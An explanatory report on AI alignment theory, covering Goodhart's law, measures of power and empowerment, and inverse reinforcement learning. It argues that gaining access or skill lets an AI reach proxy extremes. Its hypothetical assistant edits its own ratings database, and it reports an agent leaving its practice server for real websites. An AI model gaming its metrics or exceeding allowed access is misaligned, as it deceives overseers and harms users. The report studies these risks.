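# How gaining power widens an AI's options and brings proxy extremes within reach

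## The claim and the terms it needs

What AI developers want from a system is hard to write down and measure, so they usually train it on a stand-in, such as a test score or a user's rating. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, often claim that such a system can behave well while it can do little and then behave badly once it can do more, even though its goal has not changed. New skills or access let it take actions that it could not take during training, and a few of those actions may score extremely well on the stand-in but serve the real aim badly.

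Suppose a company trains an assistant on user ratings. When a user asks a question, the assistant can give a vague answer, a correct one, or one that is both correct and clear. Each answer has one score for the rating it receives and another for how much it helps the user, though nobody can observe the second score directly. Later, the company connects the assistant to its internal systems, which lets the assistant edit the ratings database.

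| What the assistant can do | Rating score | Real help | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a vague answer | 3 | 2 | from the start |
| Give a correct answer | 6 | 6 | from the start |
| Give a correct and clear answer | 8 | 8 | from the start |
| Edit the ratings database | 100 | −20 | after it gains access |

Before the change, the option with the highest rating is also the most helpful one. Afterwards, the highest-rated option is to edit the database, which helps no user and ruins the company's records. The assistant seeks high ratings in both cases, and only its set of options has grown.

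An *option* is an action, plan or policy that an agent can carry out in its situation, and the agent's *option set*, A, is all the options it has at a given time. The assistant starts with a weak set, A0, of three ways to answer, and ends with a wider set, A1, which contains the same three and the edit. The *intended goal*, V, is what the designers or users want, expressed as a score on options. The *proxy*, U, is the measure that the agent pursues in place of V. A *proxy extreme* is an option whose proxy score is far above any in the weak set, as 100 is far above 8. In the simplest version, the agent picks the option in A with the highest U.

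V does not appear in that rule, so it affects the outcome only to the extent that U happens to track it over the available options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general version of the rule, in which each option is a lottery (a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities) and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected score. The ratings example works the same way under both versions.

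### Where the proxy comes from

One source of proxies is a flawed reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants, people choose between pairs of outputs, developers train a neural network to predict those choices, and the AI learns to score well on a reward derived from that network. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat this reward as an approximation to the designer's true preferences that contains no more information about them than the designer put in. The reward still assigns a number to cases the comparisons did not cover, and nothing ensures that the number is right.

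The other source is learning. Even with a decent reward, the AI may come to want something that was only correlated with reward in training. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the training data fit "do what genuinely helps" and "do what makes the human say it helped" equally well. The page also claims that today's systems have learned to pursue the thumbs-up, and it cites their flattery of users. Flattery shows that approval has shaped their behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they want high ratings, because a plain habit of praising people would look much the same from outside.

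If the assistant's proxy is the number stored in the database, editing that number scores 100. If it has instead learned to want users who look pleased, the edit gains it nothing, and the new option to worry about is one that lets it influence users' moods. So which options are proxy extremes depends on which proxy the assistant learned in training, and developers may not know which one that is.

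Proxies also differ in how they relate to the goal. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), focuses on proxies that leave out part of the goal, as a step count leaves out most of what makes up health. He also mentions proxies that include everything relevant but weigh it wrongly, and proxies that measure something else that tends to accompany the goal. User ratings are of this last kind, since a rating is not part of being helped.

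### Goodhart's law and the extremal case

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities collapse when authorities use them for control. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, gives the example of a rule that banks must hold 3% in capital reserves under some exact definition. Accountants rework the balance sheet until it meets the definition, and the figure becomes a poorer guide to whether the bank is sound.

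Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, with examples from basketball. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing by a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the chosen option is less good than its score suggests. For example, a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is shorter. In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy relates to the goal differently at extreme proxy values than at ordinary ones. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal, as when a man takes up basketball in order to grow taller. In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second party with its own aims learns what the measure is and games it, as when a recruit lies about his height.

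The rest of this report relies mainly on the extremal type. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A scout who correctly noticed that taller people tend to be better at basketball, and so always chose the tallest person available, would have signed him anyway. The rule described the people it came from well enough, but so few people are close to Wadlow's height that cases like his can contradict it completely and barely change the overall correlation.

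*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces extremal failures to two causes. First, people may have learned a simplified relationship from a limited range of cases, leaving out terms that are too small to notice in that range but grow large outside it. Second, the world may work differently past some threshold. For example, a wind gauge can read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, and the link between the reading and the damage no longer holds. Garrabrant also has a small mathematical model of the extremal case, in which the boundary of what is possible, rather than the correlation, determines the choice.

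Garrabrant observes that if noise is the only problem, one should still take the option with the highest proxy score. It will turn out worse than its score suggests, but it remains the best bet, so on this view a longer list of options is welcome. This holds only when the noise is well behaved. In an example on Arbital, an agent has five actions each worth 10, which it can estimate to within about 2, and five each worth −20, which it can estimate only to within about 100. The agent will probably pick one of the bad five, because the errors are large enough to push one of their estimates above all the others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the general point that as very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, optimizing the proxy harder becomes first useless and then harmful. Extremal failure is therefore the clearest way a wider set of options can do harm,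 but the wrong kind of noise can also make it harmful.

The ratings edit fits more than one category. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a teacher who alters students' grades. They call this metric manipulation and classify it as causal Goodhart, because the teacher sets the measure directly without changing what the students have learned. An assistant that edits its own ratings does the same thing. The edit is also a proxy extreme, because its score of 100 is far outside the range in which ratings and help agreed. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together, and the claim about power requires only that the option was missing from A0 and scores far above everything in it.

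### The claim in four steps

Arbital's *Context disaster* comes close to stating the whole claim, under the label "more possibilities, more problems". In its main example, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can do that only by pleasing people with good work. As it grows more capable, it gains other ways, from stretching faces with robotic fingers to giving people heroin, and eventually it can cover everything within reach with microscopic smiley faces. The article puts this in symbols close to those above. If V is zero when nobody runs the AI, the problem exists when the policy with the highest U in the narrow space has a positive expected V and the policy with the highest U in the wider space has a negative one. In the ratings example, the two values are 8 and −20.

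The problem described here does not require deception. The assistant wrote clear answers because they were the best way it had to get high ratings, not because it was waiting for a chance to act differently. Arbital treats separately the case of an AI that sees that its aims differ from its programmers' and behaves well for now to deceive them.

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Gaining power enlarges the agent's option set, from A0 to A1.
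2. Training and testing constrained the proxy only over A0.
3. A1 contains proxy extremes at which the intended goal is badly served.
4. The agent finds those options and chooses them.

Each step can fail. Whether power enlarges the option set depends partly on what one means by power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines theorems by Turner and colleagues, who understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If power is just the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, it is nearly true by definition that more power means more options. It is then less certain whether a particular gain increases power, since a promotion, a budget or a set of passwords may add some options and remove others. An assistant that gains the database but loses contact with users has a different option set, which no longer contains A0. Tarsney proves a related result, that without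 information about an agent's final goals, no suitable notion of power ranks its choices in many situations. He thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

A cautious engineer would dispute the step about training. The philosopher John Danaher has raised the objection that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. Arbital replies with an analogy to two barrels. Random draws from one barrel support a statistical guarantee about further draws from that barrel but not about draws from another, and giving an AI more options is like switching barrels. The guarantee no longer holds, but good behaviour may still carry over. People often generalize to new conditions when they have reason to think the relevant property is stable, and Arbital accepts this for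 the mass of the electron, which nobody expects to change from one year to the next. Developers can also narrow the gap between training and deployment by including the new options in training, for instance by giving the assistant a mock ratings database and penalizing any edit, but they can do this only for options they foresee. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI able to do hard, novel science must pick up new facts and skills as it works, so its capabilities will keep changing after training.

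Even if the set of options grows beyond what training covered, the new options that score highest on the proxy may be harmless, or even good. Neth gives an example with a limited budget in which the true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to zero and ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for a world that began with 2 of each, a total of 4. The outcome depends on how good things were at the start and how much harm neglect can do. Arbital concedes that nobody has yet written out convincingly the exact conditions under which a search for high proxy value (U) finds options with low true value (V), so one has to show case by case that a given wider set contains harmful extremes.

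The last step contains two claims, that the agent finds the extreme option and that it takes it. An assistant may have write access to the database and never work out that an edit would raise its ratings. The edit is still in its option set in the sense used here, but not in Arbital's sense, which counts only policies that the AI can understand and invent. Marklund and colleagues build this distinction into their model by keeping the set of policies fixed and defining capability as knowledge of how the environment works. A robot that runs on an untrained network falls over and is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary reward remakes the world to suit that reward. Under their conditions, catastrophe results from the agent's competence, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities does valuable work with the same proxy.

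The model assumes without proof that pursuing an arbitrary objective with full competence turns out far worse than acting at random. This is plausible for a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves. The model also covers only fixed objectives that score outcomes, so it excludes objectives that score the actions themselves, as when an AI learns to imitate what people do.

Real systems also may not choose by maximizing anything. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximization "undeniably a substantive assumption" and doubts the argument that heavy optimization must produce agents that maximize expected utility. An assistant trained into a habit of writing clear answers, with no standing desire for high ratings, could have access to the database for years and leave it alone.

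## Power measured as the range of things an agent can do

The first step in the argument is that an agent that gains power has a larger option set. Checking this requires a way to measure the size of an option set, and researchers in three fields have proposed measures. Economists wanted to compare how much freedom of choice people have. Artificial life researchers wanted to give simulated animals and robots something to aim for when they have no task. AI researchers wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power.

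### Counting options

The simplest way to measure an agent's range of options is to count them. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) start from three conditions that look hard to reject. First, any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. Second, two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other. Anyone who accepts all three conditions has to rank sets by the number of options in them.

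To see why, call four possible answers a, b, c and d. The sets {a} and {c} rank equal, so adding b to both means {a, b} ranks equal to {b, c}. The sets {b} and {d} also rank equal, so adding c to both means {b, c} ranks equal to {c, d}. Every pair therefore ranks equal to every other pair. A pair ranks above a single option, so adding a third option to both sides shows that three options rank above two, and so on.

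Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule naive. The assistant from the ratings example went from three options to four when it gained access to the database, but learning to open its clear answer with a different greeting would have added an option too. The three conditions rule out weighing options by how much they differ or how much anyone cares about them.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, saw a similar problem with counting actions. In the board game Othello, a player with more legal moves usually stands better, but many of an agent's actions lead to the same result. They therefore measure how much an agent can influence what it later observes:

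Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing a, of I(a; o)

Here a is a sequence of n actions and o is what the agent observes after the last of them. I is mutual information, the average number of bits the observation reveals about which actions the agent took. Engineers call the maximum the *channel capacity*, because the same formula gives the most information a telephone line or radio link can carry.

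If every action has one certain result, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject. Four outcomes give 2 bits and 1,024 give 10. A robot that can step in four directions or stay put on an open grid has 3,125 different sequences of five actions, but they lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits.

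An agent's measured empowerment depends on what it can observe. If the assistant never reads the ratings database, editing the database doesn't change what the assistant later observes, so the edit adds nothing to its empowerment, even though it ruins the company's records. Many later papers avoid this by measuring influence over the state of the world instead. The computation needed for an exact calculation also grows quickly. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions.

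### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put a number on the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write it in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The agent is in state s. R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and represents one possible goal. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. E is an average over many possible goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

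In a toy case, the agent can move in one step to any of k outcomes and stay there. Across goals, the outcomes' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. POWER is then the value of the best outcome, averaged over goals. The best of k values is below x only if all k are, which has probability x^k, so the average is k/(k + 1).

| Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Average value of the best outcome |
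|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 6.63 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

The last column flattens out because no outcome can be worth more than 1. An agent with 99 outcomes that gained a million more would improve its average by less than 0.01. A proxy extreme such as the database edit requires a goal that scores outcomes very unevenly, so a larger option set does not necessarily contain one.

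For more complicated environments, Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most goals. They compare two states, where the futures open to the agent from the first include a copy of those open from the second. They then take any distribution of goals and shuffle, in every possible way, which states get which rewards. The first state has more POWER under at least as many shuffles as the second does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this treats all shuffles alike, whereas designers try to pick good rewards.

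Going to the state with more POWER also isn't always the best choice. In one of their examples, an action that leads to POWER of 3/4 is best for only a third of goals, and one that leads to POWER of 2/3 is best for the other two thirds. This matters for whether agents will seek power, but the argument about proxy extremes doesn't require them to seek it. An agent can also be given options, as when the company in the ratings example gave the AI access.

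### What more options guarantee, and for whom

When an agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones, the best score it can attain on any fixed measure never falls, because it can ignore the new options. This holds for the intended goal as well as the proxy. When the assistant gains database access, it can still give the clear answer, so the best attainable help to users stays the same. But the assistant chooses by rating, so it edits the database instead of giving the clear answer.

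A larger set of options benefits whoever chooses from it, by the standard they use to choose. Option counts, empowerment and POWER all leave out who is choosing and what happens to everyone else. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others.

The measures can give very different results when an agent has many trivial options and few important ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four possible goals and works through a robot with two settings. In the first setting, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, but can't reach any of the goals. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second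 setting, the switches don't work, but the person can reach whichever goal they have. This allows only 13 histories (four goals, each reached at one of three times, or no goal reached), or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the first setting, even though the person can't reach their goal in it.

POWER does better here only if the chosen distribution of goals reflects what people care about. If every arrangement of the switches gets its own independent value, the switches count as much as anything else. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to this choice, and that even a dead end can have the maximum POWER if all the weight falls on a single state.

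The disagreement also appears in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked each environment's states by empowerment and by a score that rises with a person's ability to attain their goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings, even though every outcome in these environments was something a person might want.

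In another example, a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one they pursue 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal can only deliver the other. The person now never gets what they want, but an onlooker can still learn 0.9 bits from the results about which goal they were pursuing, the same as before. Empowerment does not change either, because its formula does not include which outcome the person wanted.

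### Possible, known and permitted

Turner and colleagues show that POWER can overstate what a real agent can do, because it assumes perfect choices. Nothing physically stops a person from picking the winning lottery numbers, for example, but few would say that this person has the power to win the lottery. They also describe an agent with five possible final outcomes, two of which each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. If the agent explores at random, it soon learns to reach the other three outcomes but almost certainly never finds those two.

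They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy case, the agent scores 0.50 while it knows nothing and acts at random. In the same environment, it scores 0.75 once it can choose among three outcomes, and would score 0.83 if it knew how to reach all five.

The option set A contains everything possible for the agent, but an agent searching for the highest proxy score can pick only from what it knows how to do. An increase in skill can therefore bring a proxy extreme within reach even if A does not grow. In such cases, the first step of the argument has to be about the options the agent can find.

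Permission can mean either access or an instruction about what is allowed. A password or access control changes what the agent can do, so withdrawing access removes options from A. An instruction such as "never edit the ratings" leaves the edit in A and affects the assistant's choice only if training has given the assistant some reason or habit to comply.

### Estimates for language-model agents

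For an agent that reads and writes text, nobody can list all the possible actions, let alone find the maximum in the formula. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead measure *effective empowerment*, the amount of information that an agent's current action gives about its later situation when the agent behaves as it normally does. They record many runs and convert the text of each observation and action into numbers. They then train two networks to recognize which later observation belongs to a given moment, but give the agent's action to only one of them. The estimate is the average difference between the two networks' scores.

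They first tested the method on a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. In the grid world, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had very low effective empowerment. An agent with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had more still.

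They then tested agents on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. On three of its four sites, agents with higher effective empowerment did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting around the site. When they pooled all the WebArena results, the correlation fell to 0.39.

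Some of the failures resemble the useless switches. In a customer-service test, the smaller models made up a variety of invalid tool calls and got a variety of error messages, which the method counted as influence. In 40% of its runs on WebArena's copy of Reddit, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the practice server for outside websites such as the real Reddit. This raised the model's score while it failed its tasks. The agent could reach those sites, but the designers had meant it to stay on the practice server.

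Effective empowerment depends on behaviour, so a low value does not show that an agent has few options. If an assistant could edit a database but never did, the value would not reflect that option. A developer who wants to know what an agent could do also needs an estimate of its possible options. The models in the study, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind the best systems of 2026, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the absolute numbers.

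### How an AI's option set grows

**Tools and permissions** are the plainest route. Salge and colleagues begin their introduction by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because owning one allows them to do something they otherwise couldn't. For software, a login can have the same effect. Song and colleagues changed one of their practice sites so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (The true quantity cannot be negative, and the minus sign comes from the approximation.)

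This fits the idea that access widens the option set, but the score does not count the options behind the login. Valid login details lead to a different page from invalid ones, which alone makes the later situation easier to predict from the action, so the score could rise even if the administrator's panel offered little to do.

More money usually widens the set of things an agent can do without removing any, because an agent with $1,000 can afford any plan that it could afford with $100. Klyubin and colleagues give a bank balance as an example of having more options, along with a chimpanzee's social rank and the sugar around a bacterium. More computing power has much the same effect, since it lets an AI search longer for good plans or run more copies of itself.

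**Skill** gives an agent access to plans that were already physically possible. When Song and colleagues stopped telling agents to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in a puzzle, though neither environment had changed. In the puzzle, letting agents remember their last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models also scored higher, but size had no clear effect in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. When the researchers added boxes or disks, the agents fell further short of the theoretical maximum, so they could use a smaller share of the possible options.

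**Running many copies** can multiply the possible outcomes. If two copies can each bring about four outcomes in separate places, they have 16 joint outcomes, or 4 bits compared with 2 for a single copy. If both work on the same database and overwrite each other's changes, they may have no more outcomes than one copy alone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent does not extend directly to several agents that interact. The gain from running a thousand copies therefore depends on whether they can divide the work and coordinate.

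**Inventing technology** creates options that nobody had before, as contraception once did for people. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a place where its actions have more effect, or by changing its sensors and actuators (the parts it acts with). A new technology is a change of the second kind. In Turner and colleagues' model, all states and actions exist from the start, so an invention is just a policy that nobody had found yet and looks like any other gain in skill. This difference matters to developers because they cannot include in training a method that no human has thought of.

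## How a change of options differs from a change of inputs

The second step of the argument is that training and testing constrain the proxy only over the weak set, A0. Machine learning researchers have long known that systems can fail on cases that differ from their training data, a difference they call *distribution shift*. They usually picture the task staying the same while the inputs change. When an AI gains power, the set of actions it can take also grows, and it chooses from that larger set.

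Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to label chest scans as healthy or diseased, and it gets 95% of them right. A second hospital buys the classifier, but the scanner there produces grainier images, and accuracy is 85%. The classifier still chooses between the same two labels. Which patients arrive doesn't depend on how well it reads their scans, so each kind of mistake matters in proportion to how often it occurs. If the classifier badly misreads one scan in 1,000, that harms about one patient in 1,000.

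In the ratings example, a user asks a question that the assistant has answered many times before, but the assistant can now edit the ratings database. Even if the edit were the only harmful option among 1,000, the assistant would choose it every time, because it has the highest rating.

| | Classifier at a new hospital | Assistant with database access |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | unfamiliar scans | a familiar question |
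| Possible outputs | the same two labels | three answers and the edit |
| What determines which cases come up | which patients arrive | which option has the highest rating |
| Effect of one bad case in 1,000 | harm to about one patient in 1,000 | possibly a bad choice every time |

### Where the two overlap

Whether something counts as an option or an input depends partly on which part of the system one is describing. A *reward model*, the network that developers train to predict people's choices, takes a question and an answer as its input. A new kind of answer is therefore a new option for the assistant but an unfamiliar input for the reward model. Developers also usually tell a language model about a new tool by describing it in the model's input, so the assistant itself receives unfamiliar input when it gains that option.

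A more powerful agent also creates new situations. Once the assistant has edited the database, the company's managers rely on false records, and the assistant makes its next decisions in circumstances that never came up in training.

An agent can also change how often it takes each option without gaining new ones, because optimizing a proxy harder leads it to options it could always have taken but rarely tried. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study reward models that have low error on their training data but still produce a policy with high *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best available. They attribute this mainly to the distribution shift that commonly occurs during policy optimization.

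One could therefore call all of these cases distribution shift. The important difference from the hospital case is that the agent itself selects the new cases for their high proxy scores.

### Why choosing makes errors worse

If the proxy is nearly right about every option, choosing by the proxy does little harm. Suppose that U and V differ by at most e on every option in the set. Let p be the option with the highest proxy score and g the option that best serves the intended goal. The loss from choosing p instead of g is V(g) − V(p), which splits into three terms:

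V(g) − V(p) = [V(g) − U(g)] + [U(g) − U(p)] + [U(p) − V(p)]

The first term is at most e, because the proxy is within e of the goal at g. The second is at most zero, because no option has a higher proxy score than p. The third is at most e, because the proxy is also within e of the goal at p. The loss is therefore at most 2e.

The loss can be as large as 2e, where e is the proxy's error. If one option is worth 10, another is worth 8 and both have a proxy score of 9, then e is 1, and an agent that picks the worse option loses 2.

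Among the assistant's first three options, the largest gap between rating and value is 1 (the vague answer, rated 3 and worth 2), so choosing by rating can lose at most twice that, or 2. It loses nothing here because the top-rated answer is also the most helpful. The database edit is rated 100 and worth −20, a gap of 120, so adding it raises the limit on the loss from 2 to 240. The actual loss is 28, because the assistant chooses the edit over the most helpful answer, which is worth 8.

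An error in the proxy does harm only when it makes a worse option score at least as high as the best one. If the edit had a rating of −100, the gap would still be 80, but the assistant would never choose the edit. So a proxy doesn't need to be accurate everywhere, as long as its large errors are all underestimates of bad options.

The bound uses the worst error over the whole set, which can be far larger than the average error that training measures over the options the system tried. If one option in 1,000 has an error of 120 and the rest have none, the average is 0.12. With one such option in a million, the average would be 0.00012, but the assistant would lose 28 in both cases.

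An average error can still limit the worst error if training covers every option often enough. Suppose every option makes up at least a share q of the training cases. An error of size x then adds at least q times x to the average, so no error can be larger than the average divided by q. For example, if every option makes up at least one case in 1,000 and the average error is 0.001, the worst error is at most 1, and the option the proxy rates highest is at most 2 worse than the best option. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* contains a proof of a more general result, that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. In the simple version here, the rarer the least common option is in training, the lower the average must be to give the same limit. If an option never appears in training, q is zero, and even an average error of zero puts no limit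 on the error for that option.

### What good choices from A0 leave open

The bound shows what developers would need to know about the new options. Suppose they have only a record of the assistant always choosing the correct and clear answer. "Wants to help" and "wants high ratings" both explain this record, because they rank the three answers in the same order. They differ only on the database edit, which ranks last if the assistant wants to help and first if it wants high ratings.

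A million more choices among the same three answers would not distinguish the two goals, because both would lead to the same choices. The number of goals that fit the original choices also grows quickly as new options are added. One new option can go in any of four places in a ranking of three. With ten new options, about a billion rankings of all 13 keep the first three in their original order.

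Even this assumes that the developers know how the assistant ranks all of the first three answers. Its choices show only that it prefers the clear answer to the other two. They don't show which of the other two it would pick if it could not give the clear one.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Researchers have studied this problem formally as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for rewards that would explain a given behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines tasks from human demonstrations, but the same mathematics applies when people watch an AI and try to infer its goals.

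Many of the theorems keep the agent's list of actions fixed and change the *dynamics*, the rule for what each action leads to. A gain in access is this kind of change. The assistant could always send a command to edit the database, but the command used to return an error and now changes the ratings.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a given policy. Their theorem covers a finite set of states with known dynamics, an agent that acts optimally and an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

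(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π is the same table for the observed policy. I is the identity matrix, and γ discounts later rewards, as in the formula for POWER. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. The condition means that, in every state, the agent's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

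If the assistant chooses once among three answers, the condition reduces to two inequalities: the clear answer must be worth at least as much as the correct one and at least as much as the vague one. Neither inequality includes the edited database, so its reward can be any number.

The theorem also shows that behaviour in one environment always leaves several rewards possible. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, because it makes all actions equally good. Any mixture of two rewards that fit the behaviour also fits it. Ng and Russell therefore needed another rule to choose among them. According to Amin and Singh, they favoured rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and also preferred rewards that are zero in most states.

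### What several environments add

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's goal, only one of which matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they express the same goal in different units. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability, and they also use the term for the fact that nobody can rule out an agent that cares about nothing. *Experimental* unidentifiability, the kind that matters, occurs when two goals would produce different behaviour in some environment, but the observer has not seen the agent there.

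Their example of the second kind is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever a shortest route to x passes through it. The agent's behaviour in this maze is the same either way. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new routes show that it does value y. In another layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. The walls determine which routes are available, so the experimenter learned about the goal by changing the agent's options.

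Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter can remove all experimental ambiguity if they can set any dynamics on a fixed, finite set of d states and see the agent's full optimal policy each time. The reward must also depend only on the state and not be the same everywhere. The experimenter can then find every state's reward to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a number of experiments that grows only with log(d/ε).

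The first stage of the method works like a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each round eliminates half the candidates, and a similar tournament finds the worst state. In the second stage, the agent can either stay in some other state for certain or take a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's reward. All of the states can go through this stage at once, so 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01 would take about 27 experiments.

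For the ratings assistant, one of these experiments would have to offer the edited database as an outcome. The theorem therefore shows that developers can learn how an agent ranks the new options if they can offer it those options, or copies it treats the same way. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues the same reward in every experiment, so it does not cover an AI that recognizes a test and behaves differently.

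Amin and Singh consider complete control over the environment unrealistic. They also ran simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where an experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes with several settings of a standard method for inferring the reward from a single maze. Even the best combination of maze and settings got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

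### Carrying a learned goal into a new environment

A reward can explain an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment and still be a poor guide in another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, examine how poor a guide it can be when the observer has unlimited data. They assume finitely many states and actions, and the reward for a step can depend on the starting state, the action and the resulting state.

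Ambiguity in a learned reward is mostly harmless if the reward is used only in the environment where the data came from and nothing about that environment changes. Suppose an agent picks better actions more often than worse ones according to a standard formula, and the observer knows the formula. Then every reward that fits the agent's policy has the same optimal policies in that environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that these rewards also rank all other policies in the same order.

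A small change in the dynamics can remove this guarantee. Suppose an action in training leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y the other half, and the true reward is 4 for each. A second reward function gives 484 for X and −476 for Y. These also average 4, so no behaviour in training distinguishes the two functions. If X comes up 60% of the time in deployment, the action still averages 4 under the true reward, but it averages 0.6 × 484 − 0.4 × 476 = 100 under the second.

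Skalse and colleagues prove this for any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, one for training and one for deployment. Suppose we choose an arbitrary number for each state and action where the dynamics differ. A single reward can then fit the training behaviour exactly and have an average in deployment equal to the chosen number in every such case. This is possible because each case involves only two equations, one for the average in training and one for the average in deployment, and these never conflict when the two probability distributions differ. The theorem applies to every kind of data that cannot distinguish between rewards with the same average in training, including expert behaviour as it is usually modelled.

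If an option was impossible in training, a reward can assign it any value and still fit the data, even without this balancing of one outcome against another, because an impossible step contributes nothing to any average. This was the case for the assistant before it had database access, because none of its earlier behaviour depended on what it would gain from a successful edit.

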